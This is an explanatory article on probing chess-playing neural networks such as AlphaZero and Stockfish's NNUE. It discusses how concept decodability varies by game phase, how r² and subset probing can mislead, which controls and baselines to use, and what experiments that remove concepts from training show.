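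Here the researchers selected only positions where the concept could make a difference. The resulting piece values therefore describe only how AlphaZero evaluates boards with unequal material. They are also averages over the phases of the game, since the formula has a single weight for each kind of piece. Pálsson and Björnsson found that piece values in Stockfish's network shift relative to the pawn during the game, which suggests that such averages can hide changes.

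The second version used six Stockfish terms: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. The team divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Before training, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant after 2,000 steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility only after 8,000. The latter three grew substantially from 32,000 steps on, which is also when probes began to predict those terms well. Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps, but it soon returned to about zero.

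McGrath and colleagues point out that the result for imbalance agrees with the probes, which can't decode it from the last block. The value head receives only the output of that block, so a concept missing there can't affect the evaluation. Threats don't fit this account, because their score also drops sharply in the later blocks, yet they help to predict the evaluation. Perhaps the network has merged them into its overall evaluation by then, or the last blocks still hold them in a form that the probe can't decode. Either way, a concept can be hard to decode from the last blocks and still be related to the output.

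Like the probes, the regression measures only correlation. Good king safety may go with a high evaluation because the network uses it, or because positions with a safe king tend to be good for other reasons that the six terms don't capture. Sandmann and colleagues measure preference for a concept without a probe, by calculating how the moves that each layer of Leela favours would change the same Stockfish 8 concepts.

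The formula also assumes that king safety has the same weight in every position. Because of the tanh, its effect on the predicted value still varies:

change in v̂ per unit of concept i = wᵢ × (1 − v̂²)

In an even position, where v̂ is 0, the effect equals wᵢ. When v̂ is 0.9 and the game is nearly won, the effect is 0.19 wᵢ. A concept can matter less in decided positions even if the network encodes it consistently in all of them, because the evaluation has little room left to change. To find out whether the weight depends on the position, researchers would have to fit the formula separately to different groups, such as positions with and without queens.

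Kramnik distinguished between kinds of position in his comments on AlphaZero's games. Before seeing the other results, he compared versions of the network from different points in training by studying games they had played against each other. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety in imbalanced positions. By 128,000 steps, he thought AlphaZero had become much better at telling which attacks would succeed, while its positional and endgame play had changed less. These are one expert's impressions of whole games, and they concern AlphaZero's play, not its activations. They would fit equally well whether the network had learned to represent king safety mainly in positions with an attack or on every board, because even in the second case, better knowledge of king safety would win most of its extra points in positions where the king could be attacked.

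## How can a probe be restricted to some positions, and when is the comparison fair?

An overall score can't show which positions a probe succeeds on, so researchers have to score groups of positions separately. Subset probing means training or testing a probe only on positions of one kind, such as endgames. There are three ways to do this, and each tests something different. With any of them, the choice of positions can create a gap in scores between game phases that has nothing to do with the network, or hide a real one.

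### Choosing the positions

Like the measure of relevance, the rule that sorts the positions must not depend on whether the probe succeeds. It also must not depend on the concept's value. If a researcher keeps only positions with a pinned knight, a probe for pinned knights can answer "yes" for every board and make no mistakes. Sorting positions by the number of pieces other than pawns avoids both problems for most concepts.

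Researchers can also sort positions by whether a concept is relevant to the best move. Jiao and colleagues did something similar with Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves at a chosen rating. For each concept, they selected positions where the concept was present, the best move dealt with it (by defending a threatened piece, for example), and the move predicted at the lowest rating was a blunder that failed to deal with it. Only 71 of the 172 concepts had the required 500 positions. Because the concept is present in all these positions, researchers can use them to measure how often a probe detects it, but not how often the probe reports it when it is absent. A test of selective encoding would also need positions where the concept is present but has nothing to do with the best move.

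### Three designs

The design that takes the least computation is to train one probe on all positions, sort the test positions by phase, and calculate r² within each phase using that phase's own average. McGrath and colleagues could score their AlphaZero probes this way without training new ones. If r² is high in every phase, a single direction in the activations gives the concept's value throughout. If r² is low in endgames, the network may not encode the concept there, or it may encode it along another direction. The probe may also fit endgames poorly because training minimises the total squared error, and a phase with few positions or small concept values adds little to that total.

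Training and testing a separate probe within each phase prevents either phase from being neglected. The researcher trains one probe on middlegames and tests it on other middlegames, then does the same with a second probe for endgames. Jenner and colleagues stayed within a single group, training probes on 70% of their selected Leela puzzles and testing them on the other 30%, so their scores apply to hard tactical puzzles and not to quiet positions. If both probes score well, the concept is decodable in each phase, although the probes may rely on different activations. If the endgame probe scores badly despite plenty of data and variation, that is some evidence for selective encoding. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a language model's training data, points out that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property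 isn't linearly decodable at that point in the network.

A transfer test trains a probe on one phase and tests it, unchanged, on another. A high score means that the two phases share a direction. A low score is informative only if a probe trained on the second phase does well there. The score can be negative even when the probe ranks every position correctly. For example, if a middlegame probe reads 2 units too high on every endgame board and the concept's variance in endgames is 1, r² is 1 − 4/1 = −3. To detect this kind of error, a researcher can refit only the constant and the overall scale on some endgames, leaving the direction alone, and test on others.

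The table shows how to read the main combinations.

| Middlegame probe on middlegames | Endgame probe on endgames | Middlegame probe on endgames | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The phases share one code |
| High | High | Low | Each phase has its own code, or the probe reads the wrong squares |
| High | Low | Low | The network encodes the concept selectively, or the endgame data are inadequate |
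| High | Low | High | The endgame probe had too few positions or too strong a penalty |

The last row makes sense because a probe fitted to endgames could have had the same weights as the middlegame probe. With enough data and a suitable penalty, it shouldn't do much worse than the middlegame probe on endgames.

### When the code changes between groups

Othello-GPT, a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, encodes a disc's colour differently depending on whose turn it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear probes to predict the state of each square. Accuracy never exceeded 75% when the probes classified squares as black, white or empty, but it reached 99.6% when the classes were the mover's colour, the opponent's colour and empty.

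When Black is to move, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing. Separate linear probes for Black-to-move and White-to-move positions would therefore succeed at telling black pieces from white, where a single linear probe for all positions fails. A probe trained with Black to move and tested with White to move would mix up the colours. If the researcher defines colour relative to the player to move, a single code covers both groups. The same precaution makes sense for AlphaZero, whose input always shows the board from that player's side.

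A probe can also transfer poorly because the concept appears on different squares in the new positions. Each block of AlphaZero outputs 256 grids of eight by eight numbers, and a probe has a separate weight for every square of every grid. McGrath and colleagues imagine a grid that marks an enemy queen under attack with a positive number on the queen's square. A probe with few nonzero weights might read only the squares where players most often lose their queens. The same problem could arise if another grid marked danger to the king in this way. Kings usually stand near a corner after castling in the middlegame and move toward the centre in the endgame. A probe trained on middlegames would have weights around g1 but none around e4, so it would fail in endgames even though the network uses the grid in the same way. A researcher can check for this by averaging each grid over its 64 squares before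 fitting the probe, which removes the location of the danger but keeps how much of it the grid records.

Jiao and colleagues ran a transfer test between rating settings instead of phases. They gave Maia-2 the same boards at eleven settings, so the concepts were equally common and equally difficult in every group. In the first of the network's two transformer blocks, probes were right 96.0% of the time at the setting they were trained on and 95.6% at the others. Accuracy fell smoothly as the gap between settings grew, reaching 93.2% for probes trained at the highest setting and tested at the lowest. One direction per concept therefore works at all settings, with a small drift. Different phases have different boards, so researchers comparing phases have to account for those differences.

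### The same error can give different scores

Dividing both sums in the definition of r² by the number of positions gives

r² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the concept)

Suppose a probe has a mean squared error of 0.05 in both middlegames and endgames. If the concept's variance is 1 in middlegames, r² there is 1 − 0.05/1 = 0.95. If its variance is 0.1 in endgames, r² there is 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Only the spread of the concept's values differs, as in the earlier example of phase-weighted king safety. The spread can also differ when the concept's definition stays fixed, if the boards in one phase are more alike.

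Researchers should therefore report the raw error beside r², since neither is enough alone. An error of 0.05 is impressive where guessing the average gives an error of 1, but mediocre where it gives 0.1. They can also select middlegames so that the concept's values have the same distribution as in the endgames, then score the probe on both groups again. If the gap disappears, the difference in variance probably caused it.

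Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, demonstrates a related problem in a setting where the best possible score is known. Small transformers learned to estimate an effect by combining the results of several simulated studies. When Garg tested them on noisier studies, the r² for a quantity they needed for the estimate fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest r² that any predictor could reach fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg calls this maximum the ceiling and compares it with a floor, the r² that a chosen set of simple inputs already gives:

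share of headroom recovered = (r² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was 0.01 before the change and 0.09 after it, so the share rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The representation had not deteriorated, even though r² fell.

For a chess concept, the ceiling is 1 in every phase where the concept varies, because the board determines the concept's value. A low endgame score therefore can't be due to a lower ceiling, though a linear probe may be unable to reach the ceiling. The floor matters in chess because the phase alone can predict much of a concept's value.

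### A probe can score well from the phase alone

Suppose a concept averages 0 in endgames and 10 in middlegames, with a variance of 1 within each phase, and the test set has equal numbers of both. The overall average is 5. Each phase's average lies 5 units from it, which adds 25 to the variance, for a total of 26. Like the earlier probe for king danger, a probe that outputs 0 for every endgame and 10 for every middlegame only tells the phases apart. Its mean squared error is 1, so its scores are:

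all positions: r² = 1 − 1/26 ≈ 0.96

within either phase: r² = 1 − 1/1 = 0

The pooled score also depends on the mix of positions. If nine tenths of them are middlegames, the total variance is 10 and the same probe scores 0.90.

As with the AlphaZero results, one-sided concepts such as White's mobility are more prone to this problem than differences between the two sides. The spread of those differences may still change between phases, which would cause the variance problem again.

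Garg's scale corrects the pooled score if the floor is the r² from the phase alone. Suppose a better probe has a mean squared error of 0.52. Its pooled r² is 0.98, only slightly above the 0.96 of the probe that uses only the phase. But it covers about 0.48 of the distance from 0.96 to 1, and its r² within each phase is also 1 − 0.52/1 = 0.48. These agree because both compare the probe's error with the variation that remains once the phase is known.

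Splitting by phase may not be enough. Endgames include both rook endings and pawn endings, so a probe that only recognises rooks could score well on mobility among endgames. When no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends a series of baselines, each with more information than the last. For chess, these could be the phase, then the number of pieces of each kind, then the files the pawns stand on. Garg also advises choosing the baselines before looking at the probe's scores.

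Random targets, on which the AlphaZero probes scored zero, need a similar adjustment. A zero score on them rules out a probe that can fit anything, but not one that reads only the phase. In the example above, random numbers would have the same average in both phases, so the control would score 0 while the real probe scored 0.96. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the true labels minus its accuracy on random ones. The equivalent difference in r² here would be a misleading 0.96.

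A better control shuffles the concept's values among middlegames and, separately, among endgames. Each phase keeps its average, but the values no longer match their boards. The phase-reading probe then scores 0.96 on both the real and the shuffled values, so the difference is zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for language models. Its probes predict success or failure from a model's activations at different points in a chain of reasoning, and some points have higher success rates than others. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same point. Each probe is scored by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes at the layers the paper concentrates on score higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

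With enough data, such a control should be exactly as accurate as the best guess from the group alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) checks this by shuffling whole sequences of labels, so that each label keeps its place in a sequence. On a bracket-matching task, the best guess from place alone has an accuracy of 0.2423. The control probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, and the real probes reached 1.000. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues used a simpler baseline that needs no activations. They predicted the most common colour for each square at each move of the game. This was right 61.8% of the time, so a probe with 75% accuracy is less impressive than it looks.

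### Balancing yes/no concepts

A probe for a rare yes/no concept needs a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of positions where the concept is present and absent. If 2% of positions contain a checkmate threat, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the time across all positions, but only 50% of the time on a balanced dataset.

Even after the whole sample is balanced, a probe can still use the game phase to predict the concept. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of middlegames and endgames, and the concept is present in 40% of the middlegames and 10% of the endgames. Then 80% of the positions with the concept are middlegames, while 60% of those without it are endgames. After balancing, a probe that predicts the concept in every middlegame and in no endgame is right 70% of the time, the average of 80% and 60%. On the scale that McGrath and colleagues use, the phase alone gives a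 score of 0.4.

Balancing within each phase removes the clue. It also gives the concept the same average and variance in both phases, so accuracy no longer depends on how common the concept is in each phase. This makes yes/no concepts better suited than king-safety scores to comparing phases.

The negative examples may still be easier to classify in one phase. In many endgames without a bishop pair, the player has no bishops, whereas in middlegames without a bishop pair, the player often has one. To make the task equally hard in both phases, a researcher could use only negatives where the player has one bishop.

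Accuracy on balanced classes also overstates how far we can trust a probe on an individual board. Suppose a probe is right for 95% of endgames with a concept and 95% of those without it, but only 1% of endgames have the concept. Among 10,000 endgames, the probe correctly detects the concept in 95 and wrongly detects it in 495, so only about 16% of its positive predictions are right.

### Controls for each phase

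Each phase should contribute the same number of training positions, because a probe can fit chance patterns more easily in a small sample. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 591 language-model probes that put the right answer among their top ten at least 95% of the time in training. On new data, 426 of them did so less than 10% of the time, and the other 165 did so at least 50% of the time. Repeating the comparison with several random samples of the same size would show how much the scores vary between samples.

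Two sets with the same number of positions may come from different numbers of games. A long rook ending may supply forty positions with the same pawn structure. If some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can do well by recognising the ending. Researchers should put all positions from a game in the same set. Nanda and colleagues, for example, tested their probes on 1,000 separate games.

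The AlphaZero probes' penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, can also favour one phase. Suppose the concept's values in endgames are k times those in middlegames, with k below 1, and the activations stay the same. To give the same relative accuracy, the weights must shrink by k as well:

k² × (squared error) + k × λ × (sum of weights) = k² × [(squared error) + (λ/k) × (sum of weights)]

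Here the squared error and the sum of absolute weights are measured on the middlegame scale. Multiplying the concept's values by k, where k is less than 1, therefore has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 1/k. If the spread falls from 40 points to 5, the penalty is effectively eight times as strong and may remove weights that the probe needs. Dividing the concept by its standard deviation within each phase avoids this. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights, also avoids it because the error and the penalty are both multiplied by k².

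The input baseline also needs to be calculated separately for each phase, since a board with few pieces may be easier to read without the network. Garg shows that this baseline can be high in Othello, where a predictor that received only who had placed each disc, and didn't work out which discs had since changed colour, was right about 80% of the time. The published linear probe for black, white and empty squares was right about 74% of the time, so its accuracy was no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between the corresponding baseline and perfect accuracy.

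Scores from an untrained network also vary between groups. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), linear probes use a language model's activations to identify what is on each square. They are scored by F1, which combines the share of cases a probe finds with the share of its reports that are correct. In the smaller trained model, F1 was 0.985 for the opponent's bishops and 0.993 for empty squares. In a randomly initialised copy, the scores were 0.480 and 0.821. The trained scores are almost equal, but training added about 0.51 for bishops and only 0.17 for empty squares. Two game phases with equal scores could differ in the same way.

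### Removing a concept from Stockfish's training

All these tests restrict the positions given to a probe. In their 2024 study comparing pairs of bishops and knights, Pálsson and Björnsson instead restricted the network's training positions. They trained one network for Stockfish 15.1 on a full dataset and six others on the same data without the positions that showed a particular concept. Each of the six then played 9,000 games against the network trained on the full dataset.

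| Concept removed from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---:|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The authors invented the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant. Neither its loss nor the difference between rooks and knights was significant.

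Removing positions can weaken a network for reasons unrelated to the concept, so Pálsson and Björnsson kept each removal below 14% of the data and kept all game phases well represented. They chose concepts that can disappear again during a game, so that the networks would still see the endgames that follow. They also estimated the piece values implied by each network's evaluations. The network that had never seen a one-sided bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, and the one that had never seen a queen advantage valued the queen about half a pawn lower. The removals therefore had the intended effect, though Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing a concept may also remove other useful knowledge that goes with it.

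They then probed the second layer of each network on a million positions from human games. For the fully trained network alone, the correlation between a concept's probe accuracy and its Elo loss was 0.69 with linear probes and 0.73 with small neural-network probes. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on the network trained without the concept raised these correlations to 0.83 and 0.92. They also predicted each concept's Elo loss from the other five concepts, and with neural probes the subtraction cut the average error from 8.84 points to 3.68.

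The subtraction probably helps because it removes the accuracy a probe can reach when the network has had no positions from which to learn the concept's value. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network instead did not help, with correlations of 0.64 for linear probes and 0.72 for neural ones. The authors conclude that an untrained baseline wasn't useful in their setting, but they were estimating importance. Such a baseline can still show whether training made a concept easier for a probe to read.

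These correlations rest on only six concepts. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, and for 0.92 from about 0.4 to 0.99. Much of the improvement from 0.69 to 0.92 could be due to chance. All six are also simple facts about which pieces are present or where the pawns stand, so the results may not hold for king safety, mobility or threats.

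The restricted networks also provide some evidence on whether encoding depends on relevance. For the less important concepts, including the knight pair, probe accuracy was about the same whether or not the network had trained on positions with the concept. A concept can therefore be decodable from a layer even in kinds of positions the network never trained on, at least when the concept follows easily from counting pieces. This fits the view that networks encode such facts by default. For the queen advantage and the bishop pair, accuracy fell notably when training left out positions with the concept, which suggests that the network encodes a concept more clearly when training rewards it for doing so.

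Pálsson and Björnsson removed each concept from all phases at once. Removing it only from endgames would test more directly whether a network encodes the concept separately in each phase. If it does, probe accuracy should fall in endgames and stay the same in middlegames. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, links to the code, so other researchers could adapt the experiment.

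### What a linear probe can miss

Pálsson and Björnsson also tested probes on a network where they had another way to check what a layer contained. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. It took 768 numbers that recorded where each kind of piece stood, compressed them to 32, and expanded those back to 768. After training, it reproduced the input with 99.7% accuracy. Whatever appears in the reconstruction must have passed through the 32 numbers.

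During training, they probed the compressed layer and the reconstruction for two facts: whether White had a queen, and whether a white queen stood on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy on the compressed layer levelled off and then declined, while its accuracy on the reconstruction was still rising or already at 100%. The information must therefore still have been passing through the compressed layer. A neural-network probe followed the trend in the reconstruction more closely.

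A low linear score in endgames could have the same cause, if a network stores a concept more compactly there. Repeating the comparison with a small neural probe would help to check this. In Othello-GPT, such a probe identified black, white and empty squares with up to 98.7% accuracy, while linear probes reached no more than 75%.

A neural probe can compute a concept that the network itself doesn't compute. If a layer preserves the whole board, a sufficiently powerful probe could score close to 1 in every phase of the game, even if the network encodes the concept only in some phases. Researchers can limit this risk by training the same kind of probe on the raw board. If the probe does as well in endgames from the board as from the activations, its success there is little evidence that the network encodes the concept. If it does much better from the activations while a linear probe fails, the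 network probably encodes the concept in endgames in a nonlinear form.

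## Are concepts easier to read in the opening, the middlegame or the endgame?

It depends on the concept. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* provides the most direct evidence. Pálsson and Björnsson split their probe scores for Stockfish's neural network into eight groups by the number of pieces on the board. Material was easy to read in all eight. Passed pawns became easier to read as pieces left the board. King safety and threats were hard to read throughout, but relatively easier early in the game and again near its end. Several of these differences could come from the positions or the formulas for the concepts, even if the network encodes the concepts the same way throughout the game.

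### Where one phase ends and the next begins

Chess has no official boundary between its phases. *Checkmating One, by Using Many* (Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full the rules that Lichess, an open-source chess server, uses to divide the games it analyses. A position is an endgame if at most six queens, rooks, bishops and knights remain in total. Any other position is a middlegame if at most ten of these pieces remain, if either player has fewer than four pieces on the back rank, or if the two armies are sufficiently intermingled. To measure intermingling, Lichess scores every two-by-two block of squares based on its location and the white and black pieces inside it, and the total must exceed 150. All remaining positions are openings.

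In the test games of Helfenstein and colleagues, the middlegame began at about move 12 on average and the endgame at about move 29. Their training set of 91 million positions was 28.7% openings, 39.7% middlegames and 31.6% endgames. About a third of the games ended before reaching an endgame, but there were still more endgame positions than opening positions because endgames last longer.

Stockfish's network uses a cruder rule, which counts every piece, including kings and pawns:

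group = (number of pieces − 1) / 4, rounded down

The table compares the two rules. Its last column follows from the definitions, and openings in groups 3 to 5 would be very unusual.

| Group | Pieces on the board | Phases possible under the Lichess rules |
|---|---:|---|
| 7 | 29–32 | Opening or middlegame |
| 6 | 25–28 | Opening or middlegame |
| 3 to 5 | 13–24 | Any |
| 2 | 9–12 | Middlegame or endgame |
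| 1 | 5–8 | Endgame |
| 0 | 2–4 | Endgame |

The middle groups therefore mix middlegames with endgames. Group 3, for example, includes positions with sixteen pieces. These could be two kings and fourteen pawns, which is a pure pawn ending, or two kings, two queens, four rooks, two knights and six pawns, which is a middlegame where either king could come under attack. A score for group 3 averages over both kinds of position. The phase weighting in Stockfish's formulas ignores pawns, so it also varies within a group.

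### Eight sub-networks and one shared layer

The name NNUE comes from the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Its inventor designed it for shogi, and adding it to Stockfish immediately raised the engine's strength by 80 Elo points. In the version that Pálsson and Björnsson studied, each input combines the square of a king with the type and square of a piece. Most inputs are zero in any position, and a typical move changes only a few of them, so the engine can adjust the first layer's sums after each move instead of recalculating them all.

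Every position passes through the same first layer, and the piece count then determines which of eight sub-networks finishes the evaluation. In one version, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, the shared layer outputs 2 × 512 numbers, which the chosen sub-network reduces to 16, then 32, then a single evaluation. A few other outputs of the first layer skip the sub-networks and go straight to the result, which helps the network learn about unequal material.

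Pálsson and Björnsson probed the shared layer, which processes positions before they reach the sub-networks. The sub-networks therefore can't directly explain why a concept is easier to read in one group than in another, but they may have had an indirect effect through training. Each sub-network trains only on positions from its own group, and training all eight also adjusts the shared layer. Some of that layer's outputs could have come to serve mainly the endgame sub-networks. AlphaZero uses the same path for every position, so a difference between phases in NNUE might not appear in AlphaZero.

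Several sub-networks may well encode the same concepts. In their 2024 study of concept importance, Pálsson and Björnsson write that they would expect each sub-network to re-implement much of the same knowledge, but they did not test this by probing the eight separately. Doing so would require new probes for each sub-network, because the sixteen numbers in one have no fixed correspondence to the sixteen in another. For the same reason, a transfer test makes sense only in the shared layer.

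### Scores by number of pieces

For the 2023 study, Pálsson and Björnsson drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero. They calculated the value of each concept with Stockfish 14.1's hand-written evaluation and fitted linear probes by ridge regression, trying ten penalty strengths between 0.01 and 1,000. They scored the probes by cross-validation, which divides a set of positions into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test.

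They almost certainly trained a new probe for each group. In his doctoral thesis, Pálsson writes that they probed "one phase at a time", on subsets that each contain a single group. Cross-validation within such a subset uses training and test positions from the same group. A poor endgame score therefore can't come from a probe trained mostly on other phases, and detecting the phase would do little to improve a probe's score. But the design can't show whether the eight probes for a concept use the same direction in the activations. That would require a transfer test.

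The published results are a plot and a short description. Material was well represented in every group. Passed pawns and winnability, a term that reduces the score of endings that are hard to win, became easier to read as the number of pieces fell. King safety and threats scored low overall, though their scores were relatively better early in the game and rose again in group 1, where five to eight pieces remain. The authors don't comment on how mobility, imbalance or space changed between groups.

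They describe the increases for passed pawns and winnability as the concepts becoming "more relevant for the model". That claim goes beyond what they measured. Their later study found only a moderate correlation between a probe's accuracy and a concept's importance for playing strength. The spread of the concepts' values also differs between groups, which changes r² even when the probe's error stays the same. They report neither the spread nor the number of positions in each group.

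### Why passed pawns may be easier to read late in the game

The rise for passed pawns illustrates the problem. Hardly any pawns are passed early in the game, so the concept's value is zero on most boards and a probe has few examples of passed pawns to learn from. The value varies much more in endgames.

Passed pawns also become easier to identify in the endgame. A pawn is passed if no enemy pawn stands ahead of it on its own file or a neighbouring one. A linear probe that reads only the locations of the pieces can give a white pawn on d5 a fixed weight, but it can't cancel that weight when a black pawn is on e6. The weight is usually wrong while most of the pawns are on the board, but it is right when the d5 pawn is the only one left, because that pawn must be passed. The probe would therefore improve in endgames even if the network treated pawns identically throughout the game.

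Winnability has a similar explanation. The programmers wrote it as a correction for endings, such as those with bishops on opposite colours, so it should be smaller and vary less while most of the pieces remain. Since it scales down an advantage, its value also depends on which side is ahead. A probe could predict much of it from an estimate of the total score, without information about what makes an ending hard to win.

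Material, at the other extreme, scores high in all groups. Stockfish's material term gives each piece a value based on its type and square, then adds up the values. A linear probe can compute this sum for any board if the layer preserves the locations of the pieces. The high scores show that NNUE keeps this information available throughout the game, as we would expect if networks encode concepts everywhere. But a network that encodes concepts only where they matter would also need to keep track of its pieces, so the result does little to separate the two views.

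Scoring a probe on the raw input within each group would show how much of each pattern comes from the positions. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the raw input with the network's first layer for all the positions together. All eight concepts they plotted scored higher after the first layer, though winnability scored more than four times as high and space barely improved. For the separate groups, they show only the scores after the first layer. If passed pawns became easier to read from the raw input at the same rate, we could learn nothing about the network from the rise.

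Even an improvement over the input needs careful interpretation here. If x is the input and the first layer computes Wx + b, a linear probe with weights w and constant d reads

w · (Wx + b) + d = (Wᵀw) · x + (w · b + d)

The right-hand side is also a linear probe on the input. So before the network sets negative sums to zero and caps large ones, a linear probe on this layer can't express anything that a linear probe on the input couldn't. It can still score higher, because the layer condenses a very large number of inputs into far fewer, and a probe with limited training data learns more easily from those. The improvement comes from the network's training, which found useful combinations of inputs, but it also depends on how many positions the probe has to learn from. Splitting 100,000 positions eight ways leaves an average of 12,500 per group.

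### Why king safety and threats are difficult

Threats depend on relations between pieces. For example, a rook attacks a bishop on the same file only if the squares between them are empty. Each input in Stockfish 14.1 relates one piece to a king, so no single input records that a rook attacks a bishop. One layer of sums can do little to detect whether another piece is in the way. Much of king safety is hard to compute for the same reason, since possible checks also depend on open lines. Given this design, we should expect low scores for these concepts in the first layer, whatever the later layers compute.

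This may also explain the second rise. With five to eight pieces left, fewer pieces can block a line, so a rook's location is a better guide to what it attacks. The hand-written king-safety term also has few attackers left to count, and it penalises a king on a side of the board without pawns much more heavily than in the middlegame. A probe could predict much of the term's value from the locations of the king and pawns, without detecting any danger to the king.

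The better scores early in the game fit selective encoding more easily, because many pieces can still attack the king. But if the network encoded king safety only where attacks were possible, its score should have kept falling as the attackers left the board, and instead it rose in group 1. The formula may have caused this rise, as noted above, in which case the rise isn't evidence against either view. Probing separately for the attack on the king and the position of its pawns would help to settle this.

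### Does the network judge king safety in its own way?

Pálsson and Björnsson's own explanation, as noted earlier, is that the network has a better way to assess king safety than the programmers' formula. Their figures for how much each concept helps to explain the two evaluations are Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result among its contributors. For concept i,

φᵢ = average of [r²(S and i) − r²(S)]

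where S contains the concepts that a linear model already uses, and the average runs over all orders of adding the concepts. Averaging matters because concepts overlap. The first one added takes the credit for anything it shares with the others.

| Concept | Share of r², hand-written evaluation | Share of r², neural network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnability | 0.147 | 0.187 |
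| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |

King safety has the largest relative drop among these concepts. Part of any drop occurs because the hand-written concepts explain the network less well overall. Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full model. The thirteen values for the hand-written evaluation do add up to its r² of 1.000, but those for the network add up to 0.749, while the paper gives an r² of 0.497 for the linear model of the network's output. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, but it doesn't change the main conclusion. With either total, king safety accounts for less than 4% of what the concepts explain about the network, compared with 8.6% for the hand-written evaluation.

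A small contribution could mean that the network assesses king safety differently, or that it gives king safety little weight. Pálsson and Björnsson argue that it assesses king safety differently, because otherwise it could not judge attacks correctly. They show two positions in which the hand-written evaluation favours the attacker, mainly because of king safety, while the network slightly and correctly prefers the defender. However, a network that ignored king safety would also prefer the defender there. Successful attacks are better evidence, because the network judged threats that included mating attacks better than the hand-written evaluation did. Together, the two kinds of case suggest that the network distinguishes real attacks from harmless ones, although the paper doesn't count such cases.

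All this evidence concerns the network's output, so it doesn't show that the better assessment is in the shared layer, which the probes tested. The limits of that layer make the sub-networks a more likely place. The low probe scores would then be compatible with all eight sub-networks assessing king safety well, or with only some of them doing so. Splitting the Shapley values by number of pieces would show where in the game the network and the formula differ, without probing the sub-networks.

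### Piece values change while material stays readable

Pálsson and Björnsson split one analysis of the output by phase. Like McGrath and colleagues with AlphaZero, they predicted each evaluation from the differences in piece counts, then divided each piece's weight by the pawn's. Over the whole game, the network's piece values were slightly below the usual ones, and those of the hand-written evaluation were slightly above. To compare phases, they merged the eight groups into four and found that the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on.

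Because the values are ratios to the value of a pawn, they can fall even if knights and rooks matter as much as before. If a knight adds 3 units to the evaluation throughout the game, while a pawn adds 0.8 in the middlegame and 1.2 in the endgame, the knight's value falls from 3.75 pawns to 2.5. This fits the authors' explanation that pawns become more important in the endgame, where one extra pawn is often decisive.

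Probes could read material well in every group, so the changing values affect how the network weighs pieces, not whether we can find them in its activations. Similarly, a network might encode the king's exposure equally well throughout the game but give it less weight once the queens are gone. Probe scores alone would not show that change, just as they do not show the rising value of the pawn.

### Threats are now part of the input

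Current versions of Stockfish receive information about threats directly. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), a test record from the site Next Chess Move, dates the change to November 2025. In *Stockfish TI is coming*, a thread on a computer chess forum, Pohl quotes the programmers, who describe the new inputs as a subset of all pairs of pieces on particular squares, and Rucsandescu (2025) explains that the network now gets the attacks and defences between pieces explicitly. The inputs reached the public with Stockfish 18 in 2026. According to the notes for Stockfish 19, from the same year, its network leaves out redundant threat features.

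One of the main obstacles to reading threats in version 14.1 is therefore gone. If the input records individual attacks, a linear probe can add up many of the fixed bonuses in the hand-written threats term without any help from training. High scores for threats in all phases would then be weak evidence that the network had learned to encode them. The change also means that the low scores in the 2023 study may not apply to current networks.

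The new inputs could make selective encoding in later layers easier to test. The first layer applies the same weights to every board, so it can keep a threat in one position and discard it in another only by clipping its outputs at zero or the upper limit. A sub-network can be more selective. If researchers could read a threat from the shared layer in every position, but from the chosen sub-network only where the threat affected the evaluation, they would know that the sub-network had received the information in the other positions and discarded it.

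Other changes to Stockfish also make the study harder to repeat. In version 16.1, the Stockfish team removed the hand-written evaluation and added a second, smaller network for quick evaluations. Researchers would have to calculate the old concepts with an earlier version and check which network evaluates each position. The main network has also grown. In a copy of the source code that still lists only the older type of input, its first layer has 3,072 outputs for each side, six times the 512 that the Chess Programming Wiki gives for the earlier version. The larger layer has more room for outputs that serve only one phase of the game.

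### Separate networks for separate phases

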